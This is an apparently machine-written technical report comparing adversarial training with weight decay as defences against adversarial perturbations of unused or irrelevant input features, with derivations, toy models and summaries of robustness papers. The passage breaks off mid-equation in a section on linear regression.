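# Adversarial training versus explicit regularisation as defences against attacks on irrelevant features

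## The two defences and what makes a feature irrelevant

Adversarial training and explicit regularisation can both defend a machine-learning model against an attacker who alters parts of the input that have nothing to do with the task. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs that an attack has altered to make it fail, paired with the right answers. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, the number that training minimises, for large weights or for strong sensitivity to chosen inputs.

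A classifier might learn to read handwritten digits from greyscale images in which the top-left pixel is always black, stored as 0. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight starts at a small random value, and training changes it by an amount proportional to the pixel's value. The corner pixel is always 0, so its weight keeps its random starting value. This does no harm on ordinary images, where the weight is multiplied by 0. But if an attacker brightens the corner, the weight changes the output, even though the corner has nothing to do with the digit.

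Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for small neural networks. The first-layer weights keep their starting values along directions in which the training data never vary, and if there are enough such directions, a small change to the input along them flips the network's answer. Starting with smaller weights or penalising weight size can make the network more robust.

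### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input altered within set limits to make a model answer wrongly. Without limits, an attacker could simply replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. Security researchers write these limits down in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. The usual assumption about knowledge is pessimistic, that the attacker knows everything about the model. Capability is mostly defined by ε, the maximum distance allowed between the altered input and the original. Researchers also assume that a change this small leaves the true answer the same.

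There are several ways to measure the distance. Suppose an attacker changes three pixels by 0.3, −0.1 and 0, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, here 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, here 0.4.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, here √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.32.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, here 0.3. An attacker with an L∞ limit may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε.

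*On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines all four distance measures. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used all but L1 and warned that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and Athalye's group concede that real attackers do not respect these limits, but argue that a model that fails against such restricted attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

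To find a damaging change, most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel it gives the direction, brighter or darker, in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every pixel by the full ε in its harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

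Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the result back into the allowed set whenever it falls outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. Because the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

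### Training on attacks

Mądry and his co-authors also gave adversarial training its standard form, as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\Delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change Δ that most increases the model's loss on a given input. In the outer problem, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, training alternates between the two. An attack alters a batch of training inputs, the model takes one learning step on them with their correct labels, and the attack then runs again on the updated model.

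This form is appealing because it offers a guarantee that if the loss stays small for every allowed change to an input, no allowed attack on that input can succeed. For a neural network, however, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the guarantee is only as good as the attack used to approximate the true maximum. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists two more drawbacks. Accuracy on clean inputs usually falls, and generating new attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation.

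Goodfellow and his co-authors had earlier used a milder recipe that mixes clean and adversarial examples:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x', y)$$

where FGSM supplies x′ against the current model, and α was 0.5 in all their experiments. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control they trained on random noise instead, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, and the error stayed at 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel when a model adds up its inputs; an attack makes them all push the same way.

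### Charging for weights

The commonest explicit penalty is weight decay, which charges for the size of all the weights. In its L2 form, training minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the price. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

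so every weight shrinks by a fixed fraction before the data have their say. With ηλ = 0.01, a weight that gets no signal from the data drops to about 37% of its starting value in 100 steps. The leftover weight on the black corner pixel is just such a weight.

The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. It shrinks every weight by the same amount at each step, whatever the weight's size, so it tends to leave many at exactly zero. In linear regression, the L2 version is called ridge regression and the L1 version is called the lasso.

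Shrinking the weights and penalising them are equivalent only for plain gradient descent, for which *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) gives the algebra. They differ for Adam, a popular method that rescales each weight's step, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes. "Weight decay" in a paper on neural networks may therefore mean either.

### The identity that links them

Weight decay penalises the size of the weights without modelling an attacker, but for linear models the attacker's best move depends on the weights only through their size.

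Let the model's score be w·x + b, with a positive score meaning class +1 and a negative one class −1. For an input with label y (+1 or −1), the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. If the attacker adds a change Δ, the margin becomes

$$y(w\cdot x + b) + y\,(w\cdot\Delta)$$

The attacker controls only the last term and wants it as negative as possible. Under an L∞ limit, each input can change by up to ε independently, so the best attack moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight. Input i then contributes −ε|wᵢ|, and the whole term equals −ε times the L1 norm of w. FGSM makes exactly this change, so *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) calls it the strongest possible L∞ attack on a linear model. Under an L2 limit, the best change points directly opposite the weight vector, and the term equals −ε times the L2 norm of w.

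The general rule is that the worst change of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w:

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\Delta)+b\big) = y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\|\le 1} w\cdot v$$

L1 is dual to L∞ and the other way round, while L2 is its own dual. (L0 is not a norm in the strict sense and has no dual.)

For example, suppose a model has weights w = (2, −1, −2) and bias b = 0. The third input is the black corner pixel, whose leftover weight is −2. The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0) has label +1 and margin 1 − 0.4 − 0 = 0.6. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.1.

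| Limit on the attacker | Dual norm of w | Margin lost | Margin lost with the third weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| L2 | L2: √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| L1 | L∞: largest weight = 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The L∞ attack can be checked by hand. It turns x into (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), whose score is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1. Setting the third weight to zero changes no answer on clean images, and it takes away two fifths of the damage. Against the L1 attacker it gains nothing at all, because that attacker can spend the whole budget on the first input, which has an equally large weight and which the model needs. So even in this tiny case the value of removing a useless weight depends on the threat model. (Pixels cannot go below 0 or above 1, so some of these moves are impossible for some images. The identity then gives an upper limit on the damage.)

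The shift in the L∞ row can be large when there are many inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if the average absolute weight is only 0.05, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9.

Both defences therefore charge for the size of the weights, but in different places. Write ℓ for a loss that falls as the margin grows, and mᵢ for the clean margin of training example i. The two objectives are

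$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(m_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_i \ell(m_i) + \lambda\|w\|$$

Adversarial training, on the left, puts the dual-norm term inside the loss, where its effect can fade once an example has a large enough margin, whereas the explicit penalty on the right sits outside the loss and never fades. Goodfellow's paper derived the left-hand form for L∞ attacks on logistic regression, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved it for any norm and a broad class of convex losses. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026), the attacker can divide one budget among all the training examples, and the damage to each still scales with the dual norm.

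For non-linear models, adversarial training no longer corresponds neatly to a penalty on weight size. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result showing that adversarial training of a two-class classifier can still be written as a regularisation problem, but with a penalty on a kind of length of the decision boundary.

### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

The corner pixel is an unused dimension, meaning an input that never varies in training. Ordinary training gives no signal to raise or lower its weight, so the weight keeps its arbitrary initial value.

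Other inputs vary a lot but have no bearing on the answer, like a coin flip recorded beside each image. These do give training a signal, but a false one. In a sample of 100 images, a coin flip will typically have a correlation of about 0.1 with the label by chance, and the model will fit it. More data fixes this problem, but more data of the same sort doesn't help with the corner pixel.

*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives a definition of irrelevance that works for both defences. A feature is irrelevant if learning its value never changes the probability of any label, no matter which other features are already known. Such features can increase a learner's error even without an attacker. In one of the paper's tests, the label depended on five binary inputs, and five more inputs were random. A search that discarded unhelpful inputs cut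 a decision-tree learner's error from 50% to 0%.

Their definition does not cover images with a white corner pixel, because it applies only to values that occur with nonzero probability, and a white corner never occurs. The training data therefore cannot determine the right answer for such an image. Someone has to judge that a bright spot in the corner does not turn a 3 into a 7, and a threat model is one way to write that judgement down.

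Then there are weakly predictive features, which agree with the right answer somewhat more often than not but which a small change can reverse. People often lump these in with irrelevant features, and strictly they are not irrelevant: a model that ignores them may lose accuracy on clean inputs. Removing the corner pixel's weight is free, whereas giving up a weakly predictive feature is a trade. (John and his co-authors use "weakly relevant" for something else, a feature that carries information but that others can replace, such as a second copy of a useful input.)

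A direction in input space can be irrelevant even when no single input is. *Weight Decay*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of two thermometers side by side in one room. Weights of (1, 1) and of (501, −499) both sum to 2, so they give nearly the same prediction whenever the thermometers agree. But the second model's output also changes sharply with the difference between the readings, which is only noise. By the identity above, an attacker who can shift each reading by 0.1 degrees can move the first model's output by 0.2 and the second's by 100.

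### What "more principled" means

We can judge whether one defence is more principled than the other by checking what assumptions each relies on, whether they hold in the case at hand, and whether the defence then works as intended.

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker stays within the threat model and that no change within it alters the true answer. Goodfellow's group argued for the second assumption on MNIST, where pixels essentially record ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after each pixel changes by 0.25. The assumption needs a separate argument for other data.

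The standard justification for L2 weight decay is a Gaussian prior on the weights, with mean zero and the same standard deviation τ for each weight. With label noise of variance σ² and n training examples, this prior gives a penalty coefficient of λ = σ²/(nτ²). For σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, λ is 1/3 with 300 examples and 1/300 with 30,000. It makes sense for the penalty to shrink with more data if the concern is noise, but an attacker's ε does not shrink when the defender collects more images. Setting λ high enough to resist attacks therefore needs a different justification, which the dual norm can provide for linear models.

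Weight decay also implicitly treats an input as unimportant when it varies little, which is not the same as mattering little. In linear regression, it multiplies the fitted weight along each principal direction of the data by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. If μ is 0, the weight goes to exactly zero, which is ideal for the corner pixel. But a coin-flip feature with μ = 1 keeps 99% of its accidental weight at λ = 0.01. The penalty also depends on the choice of units. Restating a length in millimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 1,000 and its L2 penalty by a million. Adversarial training has the same problem, since a radius of 0.1 also means something different in each unit.

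Adversarial training is meant to give low error against every attack in the threat model. This is measured by robust accuracy, the share of correct answers on attacked inputs, which is informative only if the attacks are strong. Carlini and Athalye's group found that most published defences were soon broken, often because they had been tested only against standard attacks. Some defences garble the gradient, so gradient-based attacks fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. Weight decay only keeps the weights small. This strictly limits what an attacker can do to a linear model, but the link is looser in a deep network, where any gain in robustness has to be measured. Clean accuracy should also be compared, because a model with every weight at zero resists all attacks but gives the same answer to every input.

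## Inputs that never vary in the training data

A model with two weights is enough to show how each defence affects a leftover weight like the one on the black corner pixel.

### Two weights, one of them useless

Consider logistic regression with two inputs and no bias. The two training examples are x = (1, 0) with label +1 and x = (−1, 0) with label −1. The first input determines the label, and the second is always 0, like the corner pixel. Suppose the weights start at w = (0, 1), so before training the model responds only to the useless input.

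Both examples have margin w₁, so the average loss is log(1 + e^(−w₁)). This does not depend on the second weight, w₂, so ordinary training leaves it at 1. The first weight grows quickly at first, then more slowly as the loss flattens. If the steps are small, its value depends only on the training time t, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (1,000 steps at a rate of 0.1 make t = 100). It reaches about 4.6 by t = 100 and about 6.9 by t = 1,000.

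The leftover weight tilts the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, study much the same picture and measure robustness by the average distance from the data to the boundary. For two classes of equal size, this is half the distance between the class centres times the cosine of the tilt. Here the centres are 2 apart, so the distance is just the cosine. It is 0 at the start, when the boundary runs straight through both training points, and about 0.98 at t = 100, when the tilt is down to 12 degrees. So ordinary training also makes this model more robust, but by outgrowing w₂, not by removing it. (Tanay and Griffin blame the tilt on something else, a model bending its boundary to fit a noisy training point. A strong enough L2 penalty stops this, because the model then accepts an error on that point.)

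Now add weight decay with λ = 0.01. The penalty is the only force on w₂:

$$\frac{dw_2}{dt} = -\lambda w_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_2 = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The weight falls below 0.01 at t = 460, and its rate of decay does not depend on the data, the other weight or the attacker. The drawback is that the penalty also stops w₁ from growing beyond about 3.4, where it balances the effect of the data.

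Adversarial training gets at w₂ by another route. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker can lower the margin by ε times the L1 norm of w, so the model trains on the margin

$$m = (1-\varepsilon)\,w_1 - \varepsilon\,|w_2|$$

and w₂ finally appears in the loss. Write s = 1/(1 + e^m) for the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer on an attacked example. Then

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (1-\varepsilon)\,s, \qquad \frac{d|w_2|}{dt} = -\varepsilon\, s$$

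Both rates contain the same s, so the two weights move in lockstep, and w₂ reaches zero only once w₁ has grown to (1 − ε)/ε. That is 1 for ε = 0.5 but 9 for ε = 0.1. The time this takes is

$$t = \frac1\varepsilon + \frac{e^{-\varepsilon}}{a}\left(e^{a/\varepsilon} - 1\right), \qquad a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

which comes to about 4 for ε = 0.5 and about 4,000 for ε = 0.1. With the smaller radius, the model is already so confident by the end that s is about 0.0003, and the push on w₂ has nearly stopped.

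| Time t | w₂, ordinary training | w₂, weight decay (λ = 0.01) | w₂, adversarial training (ε = 0.1) | w₂, adversarial training (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 460 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4,030 | 1 | below 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on the threat model. Under an L2 limit of 0.1, w₂ is still about 0.73 at t = 4,000. The best L2 attack points directly opposite the weight vector, so once w₁ is large, nearly all of the perturbation goes into the first input and very little into the second.

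A single leftover weight isn't dangerous. At t = 100 the ordinary model has a margin of 4.6, and an L∞ attack with ε = 0.1 reduces it by less than 0.6. But if the model has a hundred unused inputs, each with a starting weight of 1, the same attack reduces the margin by 10.5. With ordinary training, w₁ wouldn't be large enough for the model to withstand this attack until about t = 67,000. With weight decay the model withstands it from about t = 120, and with adversarial training from about t = 6.

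This reverses the order in the table. While attacks succeed, s is close to 1 and adversarial training pushes all hundred weights towards zero at nearly full strength. By t = 6 it has reduced each of them only to 0.45, but it has also raised w₁ to 5, which is enough to stop the attacks. The push then fades (researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw), and the weights don't reach zero until about t = 1,800. Weight decay takes longer to stop the attack but removes the weights sooner.

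### Stored attacks, random noise and deletion

Adversarial training depends on making new attacks as the model changes. Suppose someone runs FGSM once, against the starting weights (0, 1), and trains on the stored results. The altered examples are (1, −ε) with label +1 and (−1, ε) with label −1. The second coordinate used to carry no information, but now it predicts the label perfectly because its sign is always the opposite of the label's.

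The margin on these examples is w₁ − εw₂, without an absolute value, so nothing stops w₂ at zero. With ε = 0.5, w₂ crosses zero at about t = 7 and reaches −1.1 by t = 100. It is then slightly larger in magnitude than it was at the start, and the attacker only has to move the second input the other way to exploit it. Rerunning the attack at each training step holds w₂ at zero, because the attack reverses as soon as w₂ turns negative and training then pushes the weight back up.

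Random noise works differently again. Add a random ξ with mean zero and variance σ² to the second input, and write ℓ for the logistic loss. The average loss is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_1 + \xi w_2) \;\approx\; \ell(w_1) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\ell''(w_1)\,w_2^2$$

The first-order effect of the noise averages out, leaving an L2 penalty on w₂ alone. For squared-error loss this is exact, and the coefficient is constant. Under the logistic loss, the coefficient shrinks as the model grows confident, and w₂ falls roughly as t^(−σ²). Noise of ±0.1 hardly reduces w₂, which is still 0.93 at t = 4,000. This fits the control experiment by Goodfellow and his co-authors, in which training on random noise barely helped against FGSM. But the second input has no bearing on the answer, so the defender can use much larger noise, and with σ = 1 the weight falls about as fast as 1/t.

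The simplest remedy is to delete the second input or start its weight at zero. Either one solves this case completely, with no λ or ε to choose. A program can find constant inputs by checking each one's variance. Finding an unused dimension takes more work if it is a combination of inputs. If the training points were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both inputs would vary, and the unused dimension would be the difference between them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most and least, would still find it.

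### The same penalty under Adam

Under Adam, the two versions of weight decay behave very differently for a weight with no other gradient. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, the gradient on w₂ is λw₂. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so λ cancels and the first steps are each about as long as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, w₂ loses about a tenth of its value in 100 steps, whether λ is 0.01 or 0.0001.

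AdamW, the version with decoupled weight decay, instead multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With the same learning rate and λ = 0.01, w₂ shrinks by only 0.1% in 100 steps and takes about 460,000 steps to fall to 0.01. So the choice of optimiser can matter more than λ for the unused input.

Adam also speeds up adversarial training. It rescales the small gradient on w₂ and the large one on w₁ to about the same size, so at ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, w₂ reaches zero in a little over 1,000 steps. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would take 4 million steps.

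### Neural networks on flat data

In real data many directions are nearly unused, even where no single pixel is constant. PCA on MNIST puts 90% of the variance into 86 of the 784 possible directions, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, into 98 of 3,072. Melamed and colleagues, who report these figures, study the idealised case in which the remaining directions have no variance at all. Their network has one hidden layer of h units:

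$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} u_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x)$$

Each wᵢ starts as a random vector whose d entries have variance 1/d, as is standard. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√h. The training set can have any size and any labels, as long as every input lies in a flat subspace that leaves g of the d dimensions unused.

As in the two-weight model, training leaves the part of wᵢ in the unused dimensions as it was, because gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs, and no sum of these can point out of the subspace. Now take any input in the subspace, and let a be the number of hidden units active on it (those for which wᵢ·x is positive). The slope of the output in the unused dimensions is almost certainly at least

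$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,g}{2\,h\,d}}$$

with a chance of failure below e^(−g/16). For images of MNIST's size whose data fill 32 dimensions, d is 784 and g is 752. If half of the units are active, the slope is at least 0.49, and a companion bound puts it at no more than 0.98. The number of training examples doesn't appear anywhere, so collecting more of them would not help.

A steep slope does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because hidden units can switch on or off as the input moves. A second theorem deals with this by constructing the attack. Write ŵᵢ for the leftover part of wᵢ. For an input that the network puts in class +1, the attack is a multiple of

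$$\sum_{u_i<0} \hat w_i \;-\; \sum_{u_i>0} \hat w_i$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each unit responds mainly to its own term in this sum. Only the units that lower the output receive a larger input. For class −1, the attacker reverses the sign. The direction doesn't otherwise depend on the image, so an attacker can compute one pattern and use it on every image, changing only its sign and strength.

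The theorem applies only when unused dimensions far outnumber hidden units, with g at least 32(h − 1)log(h²d). At d = 784 and g = 752, this allows at most three hidden units, and a network with 100 would need about 64,000 unused dimensions. The guaranteed attack can also be up to 46 times as long as the network's output is large, if a quarter of the units are active and count against the current answer. The theorem therefore describes how the attack scales but gives little information about its size on MNIST. Melamed's group attributed the condition on g to their method of proof, and in their experiments much wider networks had the same weakness.

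Smaller starting weights reduce the slope in direct proportion. If the entries start 40 times smaller than usual (at d = 784), the slope in the unused dimensions is at most 1/√d, or 0.036. An L2 penalty does the same thing gradually. After T steps with learning rate η, the bound is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,a\,g}{h\,d}}$$

which is the exponential decay of w₂ over again. Training with the penalty has the same effect in these dimensions as starting with smaller weights.

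Weight decay does remove these leftover weights, but at ordinary settings a short training run may leave most of them in place. A learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common values for image classifiers, give ηλ = 0.00005. Reducing the slope to 0.036 then takes about 74,000 steps, or 157 passes through MNIST in batches of 128. After ten passes, the weights are still at 79% of their starting size. Practitioners also usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay further.

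The experiments test the two remedies unevenly. The L2 penalty appears only in tiny demonstrations, one with 7 points on a line in the plane and the other with 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions. The decision boundary passed close to the data until the penalty moved it well away in the unused direction, an effect that also appeared in a five-layer network.

The larger experiments vary only the starting weights. Melamed's group trained three-layer networks on random points from a sphere that filled 28 of 784 dimensions, and on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. They then used PGD on 200 points to measure the size of the change needed to flip the network's answer. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to changes in the unused dimensions and to unrestricted changes, but had almost no effect on attacks confined to the dimensions that the data use. The theory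 predicts this, since the leftover weights play no part in those attacks. Removing those weights is therefore only a partial defence.

In deep networks, an attacker can also exploit how one layer amplifies the next, which a penalty on each layer's weights controls only loosely. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, say that standard weight penalties do not generally make a network robust. They instead penalised the whole network's response along its own sensitive directions. On MNIST, this matched adversarial training with three PGD steps for changes of up to 2% of the image's L2 norm.

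### Would longer training be enough?

In the two-weight model, w₁ eventually outgrows w₂, and the same thing happens in a network. The process is slow, and in the two-weight model w₂ is still 7% of w₁ at t = 1,000,000. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object to Melamed's explanation because, if training continued forever, the useful weights would grow without limit and the leftover weights would become negligible by comparison. The weakness that Melamed's group found therefore comes from large starting weights and finite training. Haldar's group accept that real training is always finite, but they think something else is the main cause of adversarial examples.

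In one model, the data form clusters. Each cluster is spread out in a few dimensions and has its own random offset in all the others. These other dimensions hardly vary within a cluster but differ between clusters, so they help identify the cluster and hence the label. The network therefore learns weights for them, and longer training does not remove the resulting weakness. For L∞ attacks, the change needed to fool the network shrinks towards zero as the number of these dimensions grows.

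Weight decay is unlikely to fix this, because minimising the loss keeps restoring the weights that the penalty shrinks. In simulations with 1,000 examples and a hidden layer of 2,000 units, weight decay or a hundredfold reduction in the starting weights helped only slightly. However, these dimensions are not strictly irrelevant, so the result limits what weight decay can do for data with such offsets but does not apply to truly unused dimensions.

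Two of the paper's other experiments more closely resemble the case of the corner pixel. In the first, Haldar's group added grey borders to MNIST images, enlarging them from 28 × 28 pixels to, for example, 34 × 34. The border is the same on every image, so it gives the network no useful information. Yet widening it reduced the change needed to fool the network, until the effect levelled off.

A constant grey input does differ a little from a constant black one. If a linear model reads 0.5 from each of the 372 border pixels, their weights together act like a bias, and training adjusts their total. It gives no signal about how to divide that total among them, so 371 of the 372 directions remain unused. (The network in this experiment was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters all over the image, and it has separate weights for the border only in a later layer.)

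The second experiment used photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimated number of dimensions the data fill stayed at around 30. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were easier to fool at the same ε. Part of the reason is that, under an L∞ limit, more pixels allow a change with a larger L2 norm. However, the grey borders also made MNIST networks weaker against L2 attacks, which limit that norm directly.

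Earlier studies found that deleting unused dimensions with PCA does not make real classifiers robust, which suggests that those dimensions are not the whole problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, using the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak distinguishes those cases, although it varies much less. Gradient descent learns slowly from inputs that vary little, taking about a hundred times as long for one with a tenth of the standard deviation. It therefore soon finds a boundary based mostly on wing length, which is accurate but passes close to many of the animals.

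The beak and the corner pixel both have low variance, but the beak's weight should grow while the corner pixel's should go to zero. Weight decay shrinks both. Adversarial training can treat them differently, because it raises an input's weight when the difference between the classes is larger than the change the attacker can make, and lowers it otherwise. This is an advantage when the defender doesn't know which low-variance inputs matter.

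The same paper reports that ordinary training produces robust networks if it goes on long enough. After as many as 1,000 passes, with an optimiser that adjusts for the differences in variance, MNIST networks kept about 80% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3. A CIFAR-10 network kept about 60% at ε = 8/255 after up to 4,000 passes with Adam, compared with 47% for a standard adversarially trained one. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals during training, showed no such gain. All of these figures come from PGD alone, and networks with almost no training loss can have gradients too small for PGD to follow. The results need to be confirmed with attacks that don't rely on the gradient of the loss before anyone abandons adversarial training because of them.

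### How much space adversarial training covers

Both of Haldar's papers attribute the success of adversarial training to the attacker's freedom to move an input in every dimension. The altered examples fill a small ball around each training point, which leaves no dimension unused. But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) had already pointed out, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, that such balls may cover very little of the region where a robust model must be right. That region is everything within ε of the whole surface on which the data lie, because an attacker can start from any possible input, not just those in the training set.

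Their PLANES data set shows how little. It has two flat squares, one for each class, with sides of 20 and a gap of 2 between them. All but three of the d input dimensions are always zero. If n balls of radius ε surround the training points and A is the total area of the squares, the balls cover at most this share of the region:

$$\frac{2\pi}{d}\cdot\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{A}$$

With 450 training points and ε = 1, the share is 29% when d is 12, 3.5% when d is 102, and 0.7% when d is 502. It falls even faster as d grows if the data fill more than two dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. For flat data of k dimensions, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls can need 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier,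 or 65,536 times as many when k = 32. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) repeats the coverage argument and also attributes the problem to using balls centred on the data.

These theorems let the model do anything outside the balls, but real models have less freedom. The two-weight model trains on attacks around just two points, but once w₂ is zero it is zero everywhere, because a linear model has only one weight per input. A neural network has more freedom than a linear model but far less than the theorems allow, so experiments are needed to measure how well its robustness carries over.

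Adversarial training carried over poorly to PLANES. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against PGD with an L2 radius of 1, and could still fool them with changes smaller than 1. The changes needed were smaller when there were more unused dimensions. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, mostly when there were few unused dimensions. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors with 450 training points.

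The test is hard, though, because a radius of 1 is exactly half the gap between the classes, so the balls of opposite classes touch, and each test point lies one unit from the nearest training point. No run used weight decay, although that would have been the obvious way to compare this report's two defences on data with so many unused dimensions.

Most of this theory is about flat data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's other data set, CIRCLES, has two concentric circles in a plane, so Melamed's argument about leftover weights still applies to the dimensions outside that plane. Ordinary networks again became easier to fool as the number of unused dimensions grew, and with 100 extra dimensions, 96% of the FGSM attacks pointed within 10 degrees of a right angle to the data. Data that curve through all of their dimensions are harder to analyse, because a direction that is unused near one image may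 be in use near another. Gradient descent then changes the weights in that direction, and the simple decay formula no longer describes them. Melamed's group left this case as an open problem.

For dimensions that really are unused, weight decay is better justified than adversarial training. Its effect on the weights for those dimensions follows directly from the update rule, requires no choice of ε, and holds for every input, however far from the training data. Deleting the dimensions or starting with small weights has the same advantages and works immediately. Adversarial training is the better choice if the defender needs protection early in training, does not know which of the unvarying inputs matter, or also faces attacks in the dimensions that the data do use.

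There can also be a dimension gap between the images a model assigns to a class and real photographs of that class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines all the images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over 10 to 20. A set with that many dimensions passes close to every image, which would explain why a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

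That correlation doesn't make high dimension harmful in itself. When w₂ is zero, the two-weight model gives the same confident answer for every value of the second input. The region where it is confident is unbounded along that dimension, but no attack in that direction can succeed. Refusing to classify inputs unlike any in the training data is a separate goal from ignoring an irrelevant feature, and it requires something other than weight decay.

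## Linear regression with variables that have no effect

Variables that vary without affecting the answer, like the coin flip recorded beside each image, are easiest to study in linear regression. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of p variables, and the n training examples follow

$$y_i = w^*\cdot x_i + \xi_i$$

Here w* holds the true coefficients and ξᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. A variable is irrelevant if its entry in w* is zero.

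Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 200 irrelevant variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that σ = 1. Ordinary least squares gives each variable a coefficient of about 0.03 in size by chance. No single coefficient matters much, but an attacker who can change every variable by 0.1 can shift the prediction by nearly 0.6.

### One objective and three penalties

Write rᵢ for the residual yᵢ − w·xᵢ, the gap between the true value and the prediction. By the dual-norm identity, an attacker can shift the prediction by ε‖w‖∗ in either direction, and the worst attack moves it away from the true value. Each absolute residual therefore grows by exactly ε‖w‖∗. Ribeiro and colleagues set the resulting objective beside three explicit penalties:

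$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adversarial training:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2\\
\text{lasso:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1\\
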